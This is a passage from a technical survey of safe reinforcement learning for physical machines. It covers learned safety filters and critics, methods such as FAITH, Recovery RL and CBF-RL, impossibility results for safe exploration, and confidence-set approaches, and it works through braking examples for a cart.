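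A common remedy is to start with a strong discount and move $\gamma$ towards 1 during training. Chen and colleagues point out that this creates a trade-off between accuracy and stability, because errors shrink more slowly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their method draws a random number of steps, 100 on average at their main setting, and takes the largest harm recorded over that stretch. It sometimes includes the critic's estimate of what follows, with a probability that falls as the stretch gets longer. A single update therefore carries information about a failure back to much earlier states. They gathered data by disturbing a humanoid at the start of each episode so that some runs would fail, then ran the trained critic on a real humanoid. It located the boundary between safe and unsafe states better than critics that look one step ahead. But it estimates whether one particular policy will fail,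 so it can label a state unsafe even when a better policy would avoid failure.

Other papers change the rule so that the discount does not move the edge of the viable set. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted rule that keeps the line of zero danger fixed, and its numerical results agree closely with exact solutions. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value is instead a reward for reaching a known safe set without a violation on the way, and it is larger for earlier arrival. The discount shrinks the reward but cannot reduce it to zero, so any positive value still means that arrival is possible. For a distant arrival, however, the reward can be too small for a fitted network to distinguish from zero.

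### Three ways to override an action

The simplest filter compares the danger of the proposed action with a threshold. The machine carries out the action if it passes, and otherwise a fallback policy takes over. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues built a filter of this kind in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024). The earlier method Recovery RL also uses one, with a separately learned recovery policy as the fallback. Sue and colleagues' critic estimates an ordinary discounted sum of rewards, in which high values mean safety. The machine receives a small reward for every step outside the failure states, more if it is further from them, and a large penalty for entering one. Discounting would shrink a fixed penalty far in the future, so they make the penalty grow with time at the same rate. In theory, a threshold of zero then separates viable states from lost ones. In practice, the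 learned values are inexact, so the designer raises the threshold until the filter is cautious enough.

The filter was tested on a simulated car whose shortest route to the goal led through a forbidden zone. The task policy stayed safe in under 2% of episodes without the filter and in all of them with it. The filtered car earned more reward than it did under the two other methods that were equally safe, but far less than the unfiltered car (7 versus 46), partly because the unfiltered car could take the forbidden shortcut. The same filter was then applied to four policies it had not trained with, including one that acted at random. Three stayed safe in every episode, and the fourth in 98.8%.

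A threshold filter does nothing until the last moment and then intervenes with full force. On a machine that balances, such jolts can themselves cause a fall. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, replace the switch with a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. They assume that the action has a linear effect on how fast the state changes, which holds for many machines driven by forces. A single straight cut through the space of actions can then separate the two kinds. If an action consists of steering and acceleration, the cut is a line in a plane, and with more controls it is a flat surface. For each state $s$, a network outputs a direction $w(s)$ and an offset $b(s)$, and the filter allows every action with

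$$w(s)\cdot a \ge b(s).$$

If the proposal lies on the wrong side, the filter moves it to the nearest allowed action.

Lavanakul and colleagues learn this dividing plane in two ways. The first needs a viable set worked out in advance, which is the hardest part of the problem. The program places the system in many states inside the set, holds each of many actions for a short time and labels the action by whether the system is still inside. Training then penalises the network for putting actions on the wrong side of the plane, most heavily when it allows a dangerous one. This version had no violations on a cart balancing a pole. In a test with a simulated vehicle, longer holding times made the filter intervene earlier, and very long ones can make it too cautious.

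The second way needs no such set. The program tries out planes, usually picking an action from the allowed side and occasionally picking from all actions. It receives a reward for each step without a violation and a penalty for each violation. On the cart with the pole, the resulting filter had far fewer violations than a method that adjusts a penalty to keep violations within a set limit. On a simulated running robot with six controls, the two had about the same number of violations. There, the task policy led the robot into situations that differed from those in the filter's training. All the data for both versions came from simulation.

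*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) derives the dividing plane from a critic. One network learns how much safety margin is left in a state, and another learns how fast each action would use it up. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Among the actions for which the margin $m$ shrinks no faster than $\alpha m$, it finds the one closest to the proposed action. The user chooses $\alpha$.

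For the cart, the margin is the distance that would remain after full braking, $m = d - v^2/2$. If the cart brakes at $b$ m/s², this margin shrinks at the rate $v(1-b)$, so the filter requires

$$b \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha m}{v}.$$

At 2.5 m and 2 m/s, the margin is 0.5 m. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter requires braking of at least 0.875 m/s², while with $\alpha = 5$ it lets the cart coast. When the margin reaches zero, the filter requires full braking whatever the value of $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ gives a gentle approach to the wall, and the user can change $\alpha$ without retraining the networks.

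Kim and Kim compared their filter with the learned dividing plane and with a threshold version of their own critic, on a double pendulum balanced on a cart and on a one-legged hopping robot. With the optimising filter, task policies earned high rewards sooner and failed much less often during training. The threshold version did badly on these unstable machines. When the networks are inaccurate, the optimisation problem can have no solution, and the filter then applies the action that raises the estimated margin fastest. After training, this never happened in a million calls on the pendulums and two-state cart, but it happened in 0.23% of calls on the hopping robot. All the machines were simulated. The filter learned while the machine was running, from random commands that it corrected, so its training data included early failures.

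### A soft limb that had to stay within 30 degrees

Lavanakul and colleagues tested their filter only in simulation, as did Kim and Kim, but Sue and colleagues also ran theirs on a physical silicone limb. Four metal coils inside the limb contract when an electric current heats them and relax as they cool. The limb's response depends on the heat left over from earlier commands and on the stretch of the silicone, so its equations of motion are impractical to write down. The filter had to keep the limb from bending more than 30 degrees while it received a fixed sequence of commands meant to trace a diamond.

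The researchers moved the limb at random, recorded the results and fitted a dynamics model to them. They then trained the filter inside this model rather than by trial on the limb itself. The model's typical error was about 15 degrees, half of the permitted range, and a threshold of zero was no longer adequate. The filter kept the real limb within bounds only after the researchers raised the threshold to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

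This is encouraging, since a crude model and a generous threshold were enough to contain a machine that nobody could model well. But the evidence is one sequence of commands on one limb, with no reported number of repeated trials. Finding the right threshold was also low-risk because bending the limb to 35 degrees breaks nothing. On a machine where crossing the limit causes damage, engineers would have to start with a very high threshold and lower it, much as SPiDR did with its penalty for uncertainty.

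### What to do when no action is safe

A strong push can put a robot in a state from which it cannot avoid failure. The plain projection formula has no answer there, and *FAITH* is an attempt to supply one. Its filter is a network that takes the proposed action $a_{\text{task}}$ and outputs a corrected action $a$. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity small:

$$\|a - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\{0,\ Q(s,a) + \delta\}.$$

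The first term keeps the correction small. The second, weighted by a large number $\lambda$, penalises any danger above $-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. If some action meets this margin, the penalty can fall to zero, and the filter looks for the smallest correction that achieves this. If none does, the penalty stays positive, and a large $\lambda$ keeps the predicted harm of the best choice close to the minimum possible. The difference is at most the squared width of the action range divided by $\lambda$. For an action between −1 and 1 and a weight of 100, that is $2^2/100 = 0.04$. This bound assumes that the network minimises the quantity perfectly, and it applies only to harm as the critic predicts it.

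In one test, which resembles the cart example, a point on a line can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit and must stay between −1 and 1, while its reward encourages it to go beyond those limits. In 350 of 4,096 test runs from random starting states, no controller could have kept the point within the limits. *FAITH* braked at once in these runs and overshot by no more on average than the mathematically optimal controller. It stayed safe in all the other runs and earned almost the optimal reward. The result depended heavily on the weight $\lambda$. When the maximum $\lambda$ was a quarter of its usual value, almost no run from a viable start stayed safe. Without data from runs in which the backup actor took control, the average safety rate fell from 100% to 84%, probably because the critic then had to evaluate cautious actions that were rare in its training data.

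The larger test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep every part of its body out of a region that stood for a person. A fall did not count as a failure. While walking on command, the robot stayed out of the region in 80.4% of runs without a filter and in 99.95% with *FAITH*, or all but about two of 4,096. With *FAITH*, it kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. A filter that engineers derived from a very simple model, in which the robot can change its velocity instantly, also reached 99.95% but kept 90% of the reward. A less cautious setting of that simple filter matched *FAITH*'s reward and kept the robot out of the region in 99.71% of runs, so the learned filter's advantage in ordinary walking was small.

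When the robot was then pushed at the start of each run, it stayed out of the protected region in only 21.5% of cases with the unfiltered policy, compared with 85.5% with *FAITH* and 84.5% with the best version of the simple filter. In the runs where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion into the region was on average 40% smaller with *FAITH* than with no filter, but only 7% smaller than with the best simple filter, and results varied widely between runs. Under a hard push, the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected region, although the reward did not specify a direction to fall in.

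All the training took place in simulation. The researchers showed a real G1 recovering from a light push beside some boxes and falling away from the boxes after a strong push. They reported no failure rates for the hardware, so the percentages above describe only the simulated robot.

### Where the failures come from

Researchers call many of these filters *model-free* because they need no equations of motion, but they may still need a simulator. A simulator is hard to avoid because the critic has to learn from failures. Each training target is the larger of a recorded harm and an earlier estimate, or an average of such numbers. If no record contains a failure, every recorded harm is zero or less, so a critic that starts from those harms never produces a target above zero and learns to approve every action in the records. It might still output a positive number for an unfamiliar action, but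 only by chance. For example, the critic can reliably learn that braking at 1.5 m is too late only from records in which a cart crosses the line.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of these critics, notes that a good estimate takes many samples, which is a problem when attempts are limited and safety must hold throughout. In experiments by Oh and colleagues on simulated cars, the filter trained for 2 million simulated steps before the task policies started to learn, while the task policies needed only 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The count of safety violations covers only the second stage, so it excludes any crashes that happened while the filter was training.

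The main obstacle to learning a filter from scratch on real hardware is the number of crashes. At ten steps a second, a real machine could feasibly complete 2 million steps in about 56 hours, but if only one step in a thousand ended in a crash, it would crash 2,000 times. *FAITH* deliberately keeps old failures in its stored data, because the critic becomes less accurate near the edge of safety once the task policy has learned to avoid it.

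The critic was still imperfect after 2 million steps. The filter that relied on the critic alone let some violations through while the task policy trained, though fewer than with either method that had no filter. The version with no violations simulated up to 100 further steps under the fallback policy before each action, and allowed the action only if the car came to a safe stop. This required an accurate simulator at every step.

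One way to collect the necessary failures without 2,000 wrecks is to make failure harmless during training. An engineer can tape a line on the floor two metres before the wall and train the critic to treat crossing it as a failure, like the 30-degree limit for the soft limb. The cart then learns its real braking distance from real overshoots. This works only if the harmless failure has the same physics as the dangerous one. It suits a humanoid robot, which can fall onto a mat, but not a controller for a patient's blood glucose, because low glucose is dangerous even in training. Engineers can also generate failures in a learned dynamics model, but its predictions are least reliable in the states that careful operators have avoided.

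In a comparison of total harm, the failures $F$ caused by real training must include those that occurred while training the filter. In the warehouse example, a filter that prevents five of six collisions is not worthwhile if training it took fifty collisions. A filter that carries over to new tasks can prevent failures there without repeating the ones that trained it. This reuse is possible because the danger of an action depends on the machine and its surroundings, not on the job. Fifty carts with ten different jobs could share one filter, provided their brakes and floors are alike.

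### What the filter does to the policy behind it

Suppose the cart's task policy was trained without a filter and learned to hold 2 m/s until very close to the wall. If a filter is then added, it brakes as the cart approaches the wall. The policy was never trained on this situation, so it accelerates again at the next step, and the filter brakes again. Engineers call this back-and-forth *chattering*. It wastes time and wears out the machine, even though each correction is right.

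Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied how to avoid it with a small drone that had to fly a figure of eight inside limits slightly too tight for the full path. They made three changes to the training:

- The filter corrects the actions during training as well as afterwards. The algorithm stores the proposed action together with what actually happened, so that for the policy the filter is simply part of the drone.
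- The reward falls by an amount proportional to the squared size of each correction. The policy thereby gets a warning before any limit is crossed, and a larger one for a worse proposal.
- Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe path.

In simulation, a policy trained with none of these changes broke a limit in 82.8% of its training steps, compared with 0.22% for a policy trained with all three. The remaining violations were possible because the researchers had softened the limits slightly to keep the filter's calculation solvable. With the filter active, the final policy earned up to 7% more reward than the one trained without the changes, and its commands changed far less abruptly. It also needed 2.5 times fewer training steps to perform well. Each step took five times as long to compute, but on a real drone computing time matters much less than flying time and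 crashes.

Five flights per policy on a real Crazyflie drone confirmed the pattern. Training through the filter raised the reward by up to 20% and made the commands up to 35% smoother than those of the plain policy. Most of this gain did not require the filter, since a policy trained with only a penalty for each violation came within 1.5% of the best reward and flew slightly more smoothly. The stronger reason to train through the filter is that it reduces violations during training. That reduction had no practical value for this drone, because all the policies were trained in simulation. The filter planned ahead using a model of the drone and a measured bound on the model's error, and was not itself learned.

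*FAITH* reports a similar result with a learned filter. In a simulation where a car earns reward by circling quickly between walls, a task policy trained without the filter's corrections earned 9 when run with the filter, compared with 19 for a policy trained with them. It was also less safe, at 98.4% compared with 100%. The researchers suggest that this policy proposed more dangerous actions, which filled the filter's data with bad examples and made a good filter harder to learn.

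These losses are consistent with the proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter does not reduce reward in the long run, because the proof covers policies that train with the filter in place. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones, so choosing the best proposal is equivalent to choosing the best safe action. Training also lets the policy learn to propose a better safe action itself when the nearest safe action is a poor one for the task.

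If the filter is too strict, the same reasoning guarantees only the best result achievable with the actions it allows. A cart whose filter assumes brakes of 0.7 m/s² will never learn to approach the wall as quickly as its real brakes permit. The proof also requires the filter to stay the same throughout. If the filter is still learning, the same proposed action can have different effects from week to week, so the policy has to keep adapting. *FAITH* holds the filter fixed during each update of the task policy, which reduces this problem, but the theorem still does not cover the method.

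### Removing the filter after training

A walking robot may lack the computing power and the reliable estimate of its own state that a filter needs. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore aimed to train policies that could later run without a filter. During training, it used a filter based on a *control barrier function*, a safety margin defined by engineers rather than learned, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter limited how fast this margin could shrink, and the policy received a reward for proposing actions that needed little or no correction.

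They first trained policies in simulation to steer a point around obstacles, and tested each in 1,000 random layouts. The share of successful runs was:

| Training | With the filter in use | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter but no reward for safe proposals did worse when run without the filter than a policy trained without one. Its dangerous proposals had never led to a collision in training, so it had not learned to avoid them. The reward for safe proposals accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Training with both the filter and the reward, rather than the reward alone, raised unfiltered success by less than one percentage point, or by about four points when random disturbances affected the motion.

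Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the share of failed runs from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues still ran such policies on a real G1 without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles when its commands would have steered it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high on which a policy from ordinary training stumbled. These demonstrations show that safe behavior learned in simulation can carry over to hardware, but Yang and colleagues report no failure rates for them.

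The drone experiments give less support for removing the filter. Every policy broke the limits once the researchers switched the filter off, including those penalised for each correction during training, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. Leaving the filter on is also safer for a system that keeps learning in operation, because each update can bring back dangerous proposals that an earlier version of the policy had stopped making.

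## What must be known before the first real trial

The safety critics described so far learned from failures, most of which happened in a simulator. Without a simulator, no learner can start with no knowledge and safely discover the dangers as it goes, however cautious it is or however good its algorithm.

### The two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers that look the same. One earns a reward at every pull, the other destroys the machine, and nobody has ever pulled either. The learner has no evidence about which is which, so its first choice can't depend on which lever destroys the machine. If it does pull a lever, let $p$ be the probability that it pulls the left one first. The first pull then destroys the machine with probability $p$ if the left lever is the destructive one and $1-p$ if the right one is, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. A learner that never pulls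 a lever stays safe but never finds out which one earns the reward.

Adding a filter doesn't help, because it works from the same observations and has to treat both levers alike. If it blocks both, the machine does nothing, and if it allows both, the learner still has to guess. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell problem" and conclude that any useful guarantee needs a further assumption.

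On real machines, similar actions usually have similar results. A cart that has braked normally from 1 m/s will probably brake in much the same way from 1.1 m/s. Liaw and Plaut assume a limit on how fast the outcome can change as the situation changes. Their learner has a policy that works in familiar situations, and it can always abstain, which is harmless. They prove that an algorithm that always acts the first time, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can safely learn when to act, and the best choice is to abstain forever. Between these extremes, their algorithm brings the average loss per decision down towards zero. The bound on its losses grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation, so it is of little use for a robot with dozens of joints.

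### What the impossibility results rule out

Most theory of exploration rules out irreversible mistakes by assuming that the system is *ergodic*, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel argued that physical systems are rarely ergodic, since a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. They proposed the weaker requirement that, whenever someone ends the trial, some policy must be able to bring the machine home with at least a chosen probability. This probability is averaged over the designer's prior belief about how the system behaves.

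The same return policy must work for every system the designer considers possible. For example, suppose a hollow has two exits, one leading home and the other into a trap. If the robot does not know which is which, entering the hollow is unsafe.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the idea with a simulated rover on a real map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could not get out of a crater. Its prior knowledge was a height map from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in a crater. When the rover was required to keep a 98% probability of being able to return, it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain 2.4 times as much as the ordinary method did. At 70%, it reduced it 11 times as much. When the required probability was 100%, it could not explore at all. When the 98% rule was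 applied to an average of the possible maps, the rover did as badly as with no rule.

They also proved that deciding whether a policy with the required return probability exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their algorithm instead checks a stricter condition that is easier to compute, so it stays safe but misses some safe routes. This guarantee depends on the prior belief. If the map leaves out soft sand, the rover's real chance of returning may be far below 98%.

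Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a broader result about agents that explore very thoroughly. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, it eventually acts as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. If no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either "destroyed" or "incapacitated". An incapacitated agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself, which for a capable machine would be a serious loss of ability.

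The proof starts from the fact that the agent can never permanently rule out an action. However often an action has given poor results, some possible environment fits all the observations so far and gives maximal reward forever after one more attempt. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying the action, so it tries every action infinitely often. If each attempt at some action carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

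This theorem rules out an agent that is guaranteed both to become optimal in every environment and to stay intact and capable. It does not apply to an agent that stops exploring, which Cohen and colleagues note may be reasonable for an agent that weighs the expected benefit of exploring against its risk. It also does not apply to an agent that can exclude some environments in advance, such as a cart that needs to perform well only in warehouses. Because the theorem concerns unlimited time, it gives no failure rate for the cart's first thousand hours.

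Their own proposal leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, a learner with a mentor either keeps asking for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner can become independent, however, if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

### Why a known safe policy does not guarantee zero crashes

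Other results concern cost budgets. The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the budget. A learner succeeds if its average regret per run shrinks to zero. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve this and also, with high probability, respect the budget in every run. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that doing both is impossible even in *bandit* problems, where the learner faces the same single decision in every run.

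The usual remedy is to give the learner a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that, with high probability, this is enough to keep every policy the learner uses within budget, provided the system has finitely many states and resets after each run. Their algorithm repeats the safe policy until it has enough data to bound the costs of other policies. It then considers only policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is within budget, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. If the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its expected cost is, the total excess over the budget stays below a fixed limit, however many runs follow.

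This assumption is still standard. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) lists it among the conditions any learner needs to meet its limits in every round. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) also makes it and describes the first rounds as the most critical because the learner has no information yet.

These guarantees sound stronger than they are, because they limit expected costs. Suppose the budget is 0.05 collisions per run, the known policy causes 0.01, and a collision ends the run. The learner can then use a completely untested policy with probability $q$ as long as

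$$0.01\,(1-q) + 1\times q \le 0.05,$$

which allows $q$ to be about 0.04. It may gamble in one run out of 25, even if the gamble always ends in a crash, and still count as having zero violations. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods of this kind generally depend on such slack. If the budget is zero, no policy can be strictly below it, and the theorem does not apply. For failure states that a machine must never enter, a known safe policy therefore gives the learner something safe to do, but it does not make any untested action safe.

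### What prior knowledge can consist of

The most direct form of prior safety knowledge is a fallback policy. If a cautious controller already runs the system, its operating record is evidence that it is safe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) starts from such a controller. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a set of safe policies, so that with high probability the learner always has a safe option. But Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) warn in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* that a policy taken from demonstrations or a teacher may break the learner's safety limits. A policy may also be safe only in the states where people normally use it. For example, a driver who never exceeds 1 m/s hasn't shown that they can brake safely from 2 m/s, but a learning cart may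 hand over control at that speed. Wendl and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that their fallback is at least as safe from every state as the best policy within the budget.

Offline data are easy to get if a plant or vehicle has been running for years. If the records contain no failures, a designer can define the failure states by hand and treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous, as Eisele and colleagues do with their learned dynamics model. The drawback is that the learner at first stays close to what earlier operators did. The records can also omit the conditions that made an action safe, such as a dry road. Records of failures show directly where the danger is, but they exist only if accidents have already happened.

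A crude physical model, such as the earlier range for the cart's brakes, covers situations that nobody has recorded. A wider range is safer but slows the first policy, and even a wide range can't make up for an effect the model leaves out, such as skidding. Some methods, such as the one in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), need only a set of starting points already known to be safe.

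Hard limits on actions need less knowledge than any of these. At 0.4 m/s, the cart stops in 8 cm at full braking and in 16 cm at half braking, compared with 2 m and 4 m at 2 m/s. An engineer can build the speed limit into the motor, where no learning algorithm can override it. The cart then learns little about driving fast, because tyres that grip at 0.4 m/s may slide at 2 m/s. Limits on single actions can also miss cumulative harm. Several insulin doses may each be within the limit but together lower a patient's blood glucose too far.

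Finally, the system may have a state in which it can stop. Stradi and colleagues think a "do-nothing" policy is common in real applications. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a beginner flying a model helicopter low enough that it lands safely if the motor is switched off. But the system must be able to stop in time, and stopping is not always safe. A parked cart is safe, but a walking robot that freezes mid-step falls over, and a patient without treatment may get worse. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method, MASE, for assuming an emergency stop that works in any state.

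### Recovery RL: learning from recorded failures

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, took the approach of collecting failures on purpose before the task policy starts to learn. Their records need not show how to do the task, only ways of failing. From these records, the program trains a safety critic and a *recovery policy*, which tries to lead the robot away from danger. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future failure:

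$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the next action of the policy and filter together. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. All three components continue to learn during the task. The task policy learns from its proposed action and the result that followed, even if the recovery policy caused that result.

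In six simulated tasks, *Recovery RL* achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per failure as the next best of five earlier methods. One task was to lift a block from among others without knocking any over. The robot received 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained a failure, and it still did well with only 1,000. It did much worse without any training on these records, and less so when the critic and recovery policy did not keep learning during the task. At least 95% of the remaining failures in this task happened while the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had usually detected the danger, though perhaps too late.

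The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose arms are expensive and delicate. The robot had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. To collect the failures, the researchers repeatedly placed the arm at random and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. Of the 6,000 recorded steps, 649 contained a violation. They then compared *Recovery RL* with two other methods, one that ignored safety and one that penalised predicted violations, training each method three times. *Recovery RL* had about three times as many successes per violation as the better of the other two. It also did better in a second test, where the arm had to avoid an invisible zone instead of solid obstacles.

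The arm still hit obstacles during training, but never while the recovery policy was in control. Thananjeyan and colleagues blame the quality of the critic. With their discount of 0.55, an action certain to cause a collision at the next step should have a value of 0.55. The recovery policy had not taken over, so the critic's estimate was no higher than the threshold of 0.05. If a collision was certain, the critic had underestimated the danger at least elevenfold.

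The experiment shows that a filter can learn from real failures without a simulator, but training required several hundred deliberate violations. These were acceptable for an arm that touches plastic obstacles but would not be for a car. Three runs per method are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

Later methods have replaced most of the design. *FAITH* and the filter by Kim and Kim correct the proposed action instead of switching to a recovery policy, and Eisele and colleagues replace the deliberate failures with failures inside a learned model. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues still store the proposed action with its actual result in their drone experiments.

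### Starting assumptions compared

| Method | Safe policy, state or action | Data or model | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | a home state | prior belief about how the system behaves | some accepted risk of not returning |
| *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* | points known to be safe | none recorded in advance | finitely many states, no randomness |
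| Thananjeyan and colleagues | none | records that include failures | failures tolerable while recording |
| Liu and colleagues (zero violations) | a policy strictly within budget | none | finitely many states, a reset after each run |
| Liaw and Plaut | a harmless way to abstain | a policy that works in familiar situations | similar situations have similar outcomes |
| Wendl and colleagues | a cautious policy within budget | offline data, or a simulator with a known error bound | smooth system behaviour |
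| Eisele and colleagues | none | initial data from the real system | a definition of failure |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | a set of safe policies | a range of possible models | none of the true behaviour outside that range |
| Tangri and Calliess | a safe policy already in operation | a simulator of any quality | a known upper limit on costs |

A method with "none" in the second column can still require earlier data. Eisele and colleagues' method needs data from the real system, and something had to control the system while the data were collected. If no safe controller existed at that stage, collecting the data was dangerous.

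### Does a crude simulator count?

Getting a starting policy from a crude simulator counts as working without a high-fidelity simulator only in the looser sense. For safety, it is more useful to ask whether a larger error in the simulator could make the first real trial dangerous.

With the approach of Wendl and colleagues, a collision could still happen if the model error exceeds the bound they assume. The cautious policy, which assumes the brakes can slow the cart at 0.7 m/s², starts braking from 2 m/s about 2.86 m before the wall. If the real brakes manage only 0.6 m/s², the cart hits the wall at about 0.76 m/s. A correct bound is still easier to provide than a high-fidelity model, because an engineer can often be confident of a range without knowing the exact value. But if the range has to include complete brake failure, the only safe policy is not to move.

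In Tangri and Calliess's method, the simulator's quality affects how much real data they need before approving a new policy, but not the safety guarantee. Their safety knowledge comes from the controller already in operation. A new kind of machine has no such controller, so its engineers have to justify the error bound in some other way. For example, they can measure a vehicle's brakes at walking pace, where a mistake does little harm, but they then have to assume that the range they measured also holds at higher speeds.

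## How exploration stays within a region believed safe and widens it

Engineers who have measured a cart's brakes at walking pace can raise the speed a little at a time, using each measurement to decide how fast the next trial may go. Many algorithms for safe exploration work the same way. The learner keeps every model of the system that fits the data so far, and it acts only where doing so is safe under all of them. The new data then rule out some models, which enlarges the region that is safe under all the remaining ones.

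Suppose the cart always begins full braking at a line 2.5 m before the wall, and nobody knows how its stopping distance depends on its speed. The engineers know only that 1 m/s is safe, that they can measure a stopping distance to within 0.1 m, and that the distance grows by at most 3 m for each extra 1 m/s. Any curve of stopping distance against speed that agrees with these facts and with the measurements is a possible model. If the first trial gives 0.5 m, the worst such curve passes through 0.6 m at 1 m/s and then climbs as steeply as allowed. It reaches 2.5 m at $1 + 1.9/3 \approx 1.63$ m/s, so the next trial can use that speed. The table continues the procedure, with measurements that happen to be exact:

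| Trial | Speed | Measured stopping distance | Worst case at this speed | Highest speed now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.60 m | 1.63 m/s |
| 2 | 1.63 m/s | 1.33 m | 1.43 m | 1.99 m/s |
| 3 | 1.99 m/s | 1.98 m | 2.08 m | 2.13 m/s |
| 4 | 2.13 m/s | 2.27 m | 2.37 m | 2.17 m/s |

The steps shrink as the cart approaches its limit, and they never take it past about 2.19 m/s. The real cart could stop in time from 2.24 m/s, but the last 10 cm must be left for possible measurement error. The cart never touches the wall if the 3 m limit is right. But if the tyres began to slide at 1.8 m/s and this added a metre to the stopping distance, the third trial would end in a crash.

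### Confidence sets

For a machine with many states and actions, a learned dynamics model takes the place of the curve. It gives a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ of the next state and a number $\sigma(s,a)$ for the model uncertainty of that prediction. The *confidence set* contains every system $f$ that stays within a chosen multiple $\beta$ of this uncertainty:

$$\mathcal{F} = \big\{f : |f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } a\big\}.$$

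If the state has several components, the condition applies to each of them. The safety proofs require a *well-calibrated* model, which means that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the real system is in the set after every episode, for all states and actions at once. The learner can then permanently discard any model that falls outside the set, but this is sound only if the system itself stays the same. When a cart's brake pads wear down, its real braking may match a model that the learner has already discarded.

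One way to obtain $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that treats the unknown response as a random smooth curve. The designer supplies a first guess and a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, which states how much the response at one point reveals about the response at another. After a single measurement at $z_1$, with noise of variance $\sigma_w^2$, the uncertainty at any point $z$ is

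$$\sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - \frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{k(z_1,z_1)+\sigma_w^2}.$$

Suppose the designer first guesses that the cart brakes at 1 m/s² at every speed, with an uncertainty of 0.15 m/s². With $\beta=2$, this gives the crude model's range of 0.7 to 1.3 m/s². One measurement at 1 m/s, with a noise of 0.05 m/s², then confirms the guess. With a common kernel whose influence falls to 61% at a distance of 1 m/s, the uncertainty drops to about 0.05 m/s² at 1 m/s but only to 0.12 m/s² at 2 m/s, and it hardly changes at 3 m/s. The worst-case braking between 0 and 2 m/s is now about 0.75 m/s², so a cautious cart moving at 2 m/s needs 2.65 m to stop instead of 2.86 m.

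The theory also prescribes a value for $\beta$. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\,\big(G_n + 1 + \ln(q/\delta)\big)},$$

where $B$ limits how complicated the system's departure from the first guess can be, $G_n$ is the most information that the measurements so far could contain, and $q$ is the number of state components. If $B=1$, $G_n=10$, $q=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, then $\beta$ is about 6.4. A confidence set of that width would make the cart far more cautious than the one with $\beta=2$.

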